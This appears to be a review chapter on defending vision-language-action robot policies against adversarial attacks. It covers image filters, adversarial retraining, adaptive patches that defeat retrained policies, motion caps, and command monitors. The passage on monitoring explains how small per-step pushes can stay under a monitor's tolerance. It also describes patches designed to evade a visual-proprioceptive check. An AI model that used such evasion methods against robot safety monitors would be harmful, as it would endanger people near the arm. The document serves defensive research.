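Operators may not recognise an attack as it happens, so a defence has to work without waiting for them. Researchers have tried filtering the camera image and retraining the policy. Engineers can also limit the arm's motion, compare it with the policy's commands, and authenticate the messages sent to the arm.

Most researchers test a defence with perturbations chosen in advance. An attacker who knows the defence can optimise new perturbations to get past it, so a defence that stops the test perturbations may fail against new ones.

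### Filtering the image

Wang and colleagues tried four common image filters against their patches. Their supplement lists the settings.

| Filter | What it does | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail | Quality 50 down to 10 |
| Reduced bit depth | Allows fewer levels of each colour | 64 levels down to 8, instead of 256 |
| Median blur | Replaces each pixel with the median of those around it | Squares 3 to 9 pixels wide |
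| Added noise | Changes every pixel at random | Standard deviation 0.01 to 0.1 |

The paper plots the failure rates for clean and attacked images instead of tabulating them, and concludes only that the attack gets past most of the filters.

The patch's size helps explain this. A square patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image is about 50 pixels wide, and a 9-pixel median blur removes specks and thin lines but leaves broad coloured shapes. Reduced bit depth might work better against an attack like BadWAM, which changes each colour value by only about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If each colour is reduced to 8 levels, neighbouring levels are more than 30 apart, so rounding would erase many of those changes. It would also enlarge some, because a small change near a rounding boundary can move a value by the whole gap.

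Filters also degrade clean images. In tests by Guo and colleagues, OpenVLA had a success rate of 59.3% under a mild five-pixel Gaussian blur, compared with its usual LIBERO average of about 76.5%. A median blur may lower the success rate by more or less.

Filters protect only the camera input. Wang and colleagues found that they gave partial protection, but do not report testing patches optimised with the filters in place, so that protection might not hold against an attacker who used such patches.

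### Training on perturbed examples

RobustVLA, the training method of Guo and colleagues, aims to make a policy less sensitive to errors in both its inputs and its commands. For a flow-matching policy, the command part has three steps:

1. Mix the recorded action chunk with random noise, as in ordinary training. The network has to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the recorded commands.
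2. Add a small error to the recorded commands, changing no number by more than 0.03. Adjust this error three times, each time in the direction that makes the network's prediction worse.
3. Train the network on the recorded and the perturbed commands together.

The loss for these steps is

loss = ‖v(clean mix, o) − clean target‖² + λ × ‖v(perturbed mix, o) − perturbed target‖²

where v is the predicted velocity, o the observation and λ a weight, set to 1. For OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, the error may move a command only into a neighbouring bin.

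The second term gives the network several acceptable commands for the same image, which makes it less likely to fit any one of them too closely. But the arm never carries out the perturbed commands during training, so the training data do not include where they would have taken the gripper. Unlike DAgger, the method does not directly train the policy to recover from a wrong position.

The other part of RobustVLA alters the images and instructions while keeping the recorded commands as the target. A selection rule favours the alterations that raise the loss most. The table shows the effect of each part on π0 separately, using averages calculated from the results for individual perturbations.

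| Success rate on LIBERO | π0 | Command part only | Input part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Five command perturbations | 44.5% | 52.8% | 48.5% | 53.3% |
| Six camera perturbations | 62.6% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |

RobustVLA reduces performance only slightly when nothing is perturbed, but it protects against errors in the camera input much better than errors in the commands. Training the policy only on altered inputs gives nearly half as much improvement under command errors.

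Across all 17 perturbations, RobustVLA raised average success by 14.0 points on π0 and 13.2 on OpenVLA. The headline gains of 12.6 and 10.4 points are smaller because they are relative to BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting parts of the image.

Among command errors, RobustVLA helped most against the constant bias, raising π0's success rate from 23.0% to 42.3%. The bias was 0.03, equal to the largest error allowed in training. At a noise level of 0.1, where π0 never succeeded, RobustVLA succeeded in 8.7% of episodes. Doubling the maximum training error to 0.06 did not improve average success under command errors and lowered clean success to 93.9%.

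Guo and colleagues also used a physical arm, a Fairino FR5, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Every policy they compared completed all the tasks when undisturbed. The researchers then disturbed the motor calibration, interfered with the serial link, corrupted the images, changed the scene and garbled the spoken instructions. Under these disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

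RobustVLA's advantage over π0 comes partly from the shortage of demonstrations. On one task, with 25 demonstrations, RobustVLA succeeded 92.5% of the time and π0 37.5%. With 100, the rates were 95.0% and 65.0%, so the gap narrowed from 55 percentage points to 30.

These trials come closer to a physical test of command errors in a learned policy than the patch and laser experiments do. However, the faults were not chosen to do the most harm, and Guo and colleagues do not report how far the faults moved the arm or any attacks optimised against the retrained policy.

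Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue against training on clean and perturbed inputs together. Training on clean images rewards attention to small details, while training on corrupted ones rewards ignoring them, so the two can conflict. They first train the network on increasingly severe perturbations, applied first to the instruction and then to the image. They then train it on clean data to restore precision.

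The benchmark has 12 perturbations of the instruction and 16 of the image, and some of these 28 were kept out of training. The table gives the largest reported gains.

| Model | Perturbations used in training | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.6 points | 7.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.5 points | 13.8 points |
| π0 | 16.5 points | 5.6 points |

On π0, the gain against new perturbations was only about a third as large, so a large part of the protection was specific to the training examples. Xie and colleagues' objection to joint training also seems overstated for π0, since RobustVLA mixes clean and perturbed examples and its success rate without perturbations fell by only half a point. STRONG-VLA does not cover altered commands. Its benchmark also uses a fixed list of perturbations, so the gains do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

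Lu and colleagues, who attacked cameras with lasers and other signals, trained their four policies on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated versions of those attacks, randomly varying the attack and its strength. The table shows OpenVLA's success at medium attack strength, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Camera attack | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
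| None | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Blinding laser | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Stripes from interference | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Wrongly joined frames | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Stripes from a laser | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

The training helped most when the scene was still visible under stripes or blur, and least with a projected image or wrongly joined frames. Lu and colleagues report that it lowered clean performance by about 3% on average. That matches the loss for OpenVLA, but the average loss across the four policies is only 1.4 points.

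π0 had little to gain in this test, because it already succeeded in 89.5% of episodes under the medium attacks. The defence raised this to 91.9%. On the physical arm, however, π0 had failed in most runs under the same kinds of attack, and Lu and colleagues report no physical trials of the retrained policies. They also trained and tested on the same six attacks, so the results do not show whether the defence would work against a new one.

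### Attacks on the defended policy

In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced EDPA, the feature-disturbing patch attack, and a defence that retrains the policy's image encoder on patched images. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by optimising new patches against the retrained policies, using as many steps as for the old ones.

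Patches were placed in both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT. "Transferred" in the table is the paper's own defence, which reuses the results of retraining on other tasks.

| LIBERO suite and policy | No patch | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, undefended | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, retrained | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, transferred | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, undefended | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
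| Long, retrained | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, transferred | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

On LIBERO-Long, retraining appeared to raise the success rate by 75 points against the old patches, but raised it by only 34 against the new ones. More than half of the apparent protection came from the mismatch between the old patches and the changed model. Retraining lowered the success rate without patches by less than one point.

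For the transferred version, Zhang and colleagues measured how retraining had changed the encoder's parameters on two other suites. They added the average of these changes to the encoder of a policy that had never trained on patched images. The two sets of changes were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.09), so averaging shortened them by about a quarter. Scaling the average back to the original length raised success against the new patches by 18 to 20 points.

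On a physical PiPER arm, the transferred defence raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

A defence against one patch attack may not protect against another. On the goal suite, the EDPA defence raised the original OpenVLA's success rate under the EDPA attack from 0% to 60.4%, but the defended model succeeded in only 2.8% of episodes under a different attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD). With SARF, a defence from the same work as AGSD, the success rate was 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD. Developers who train a model against one attack therefore need to test it against other attacks and new versions of the original.

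### Limits on motion

The controller can also restrict commands, whatever produced them. For example, a 5 mm cap on each movement would fully correct an attack that stretches a 5 mm step to 20 mm in the same direction. The cap would not stop an attack that reverses the step, because the movement is still 5 mm long. At LIBERO's 20 commands a second, an arm that reversed every 5 mm step would be 200 mm from its intended position after one second.

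The cap limits the size of a movement but not its direction. It also lets small persistent errors through. The constant bias tested on π0 shifts the target by a total of only 2.6 mm per command, so it would often fall within the cap.

The controller should shorten the movement by scaling all axes by the same factor. Limiting each axis separately, as LIBERO's clipping does, can change the movement's direction and leave it longer than the cap. For example, limiting each axis to 5 mm would turn a 20 mm jump of (16, 12, 0) mm into (5, 5, 0) mm, which is 7.1 mm long.

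A tight cap on step size slows normal work. If a policy usually crosses the table in 20 mm steps, a 5 mm cap makes the crossing take four times as long, and the policy may run out of time. A cap that tightened only near objects or people would slow the robot less, but the controller would need a reliable way to locate them, preferably without using the camera under attack.

Other limits address different hazards. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a permitted region, but the arm can still knock over a glass there. A force limit makes a collision gentler but does not prevent it.

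ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, combines several of these limits. Its 2025 edition includes much of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. When someone moves a robot manually at reduced speed, the tool may travel at no more than 250 mm a second, or 12.5 mm per command at LIBERO's rate. The reversed 5 mm steps are within this limit, at 100 mm a second.

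The standard allows two main approaches where people and robots share a space. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that it comes to rest before contact. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below limits that depend on the body part. The first approach blocks some movements in the wrong direction, because it keeps the arm from getting too close to a person, but neither approach checks that the arm is moving toward the right object.

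Wang and colleagues point out that robot safety research has focused on naturally occurring hazards rather than attackers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, but meeting the standard does not show that a policy withstands adversarial patches.

Motion limits can cover all three entry points, because every command passes through the controller. They work only if the attacker cannot change the command after the controller applies them, as Alemzadeh and colleagues did on the Raven II. An attacker can also trigger an automatic stop to interrupt the task, as Bonaci and colleagues found. None of the attack studies on learned policies measures how much a given limit would reduce harm or how many tasks it would stop the robot from completing.

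### Checking motion and perception

A monitor can compare the movement that the policy commanded with the movement that the arm made:

discrepancy = measured movement − expected movement

The expected movement has to allow for the arm's normal lag. If the policy outputs a command to move 5 mm to the right and an attacker reverses it, the arm moves 5 mm to the left, a discrepancy of 10 mm.

A monitor that compares the arm's measured position with its command works only if it receives the original command by a path that the attacker cannot alter. If it receives the altered command, the arm appears to be moving correctly. The position measurement needs the same protection, as Ueda and Blevins's undetectable attack on a FANUC arm showed.

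The monitor also needs to add up discrepancies over time. If it tolerates errors of up to 1 mm per step, an attacker can push the arm 0.5 mm to one side at every step, which moves it 10 mm in a second at 20 steps per second. A running total would expose this push, but ordinary calibration errors also accumulate, so a low threshold would cause false alarms. False alarms that stop the arm reduce the robot's performance when there is no attack.

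Comparing commands with motion cannot detect an attack through the camera, because the policy itself outputs the wrong movement and the arm follows it correctly. For the same reason, a plausible predicted future from a world-action model does not show that its commands are safe.

Joint sensors can still help detect camera attacks. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use them to calculate where the robot should appear in the image. Their method then examines the policy's visual features to find which parts of the image the policy treats as robot. It measures the disagreement as

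disagreement = √(sum of weight × distance²)

Each weight is the share of robot-like features at one place in the image, and each distance is how far that place is from the robot's expected outline. If 80% of the weight is inside the outline and the other 20% is on a patch 100 pixels away, the disagreement is √(0.2 × 100²), or about 45 pixels.

When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the method finds the image regions that contribute most to it and stops the encoder from using them. The method needs no retraining but requires a calibrated camera and a model of the robot's shape. A false alarm would hide part of a clean image from the policy.

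Their analysis also supports the suspicion that some patches work by resembling a robot. A patch from the action discrepancy attack produced strong robot-like features at its own location. Another attack instead suppressed the real arm's features.

Wang, Xu and Li report that the check detected attacks effectively and raised task success on OpenVLA and π0. They also tested it on a physical WidowX arm. They then designed two attacks to evade the check, one that preserved the features of the real robot and one that tried to keep the disagreement low. Both disrupted the task less effectively, which is better evidence for the defence than a test with old patches alone.

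The check relies on an attack disturbing how the policy perceives the robot. It might miss a patch that changed only the apparent position of the bowl. It would also miss an attacker who rewrites commands, because the real arm moves and its joint readings still match the camera image. The check can supplement a comparison of commanded and measured motion but cannot replace it.

### Authenticating the command link

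Authentication protects messages between the policy and the arm. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code from each command. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching code for an altered command.

A replayed command would still carry a valid code. To prevent replay, the sender includes a number that increases with every message, and the receiver rejects any number it has already accepted. Camera images sent over the network need the same protection.

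Authentication does not prevent delays. If the two machines have synchronised clocks, the receiver can discard late commands, so that a delayed command becomes a lost one. This may help when only a few commands are late, since delays did more harm than losses in *LIBERO-MOR*, but the arm stops if every command is late.

Checking an authentication code should not change the policy's success rate when there is no attack, as long as the extra computation does not delay commands. Authentication does not protect against a printed patch, because the sender will compute a valid code for whatever command the policy produces. An attacker who controls the policy's computer can also authenticate any command. None of the defence studies described here tests authentication or compares commanded with measured motion on an arm directed by a learned policy.
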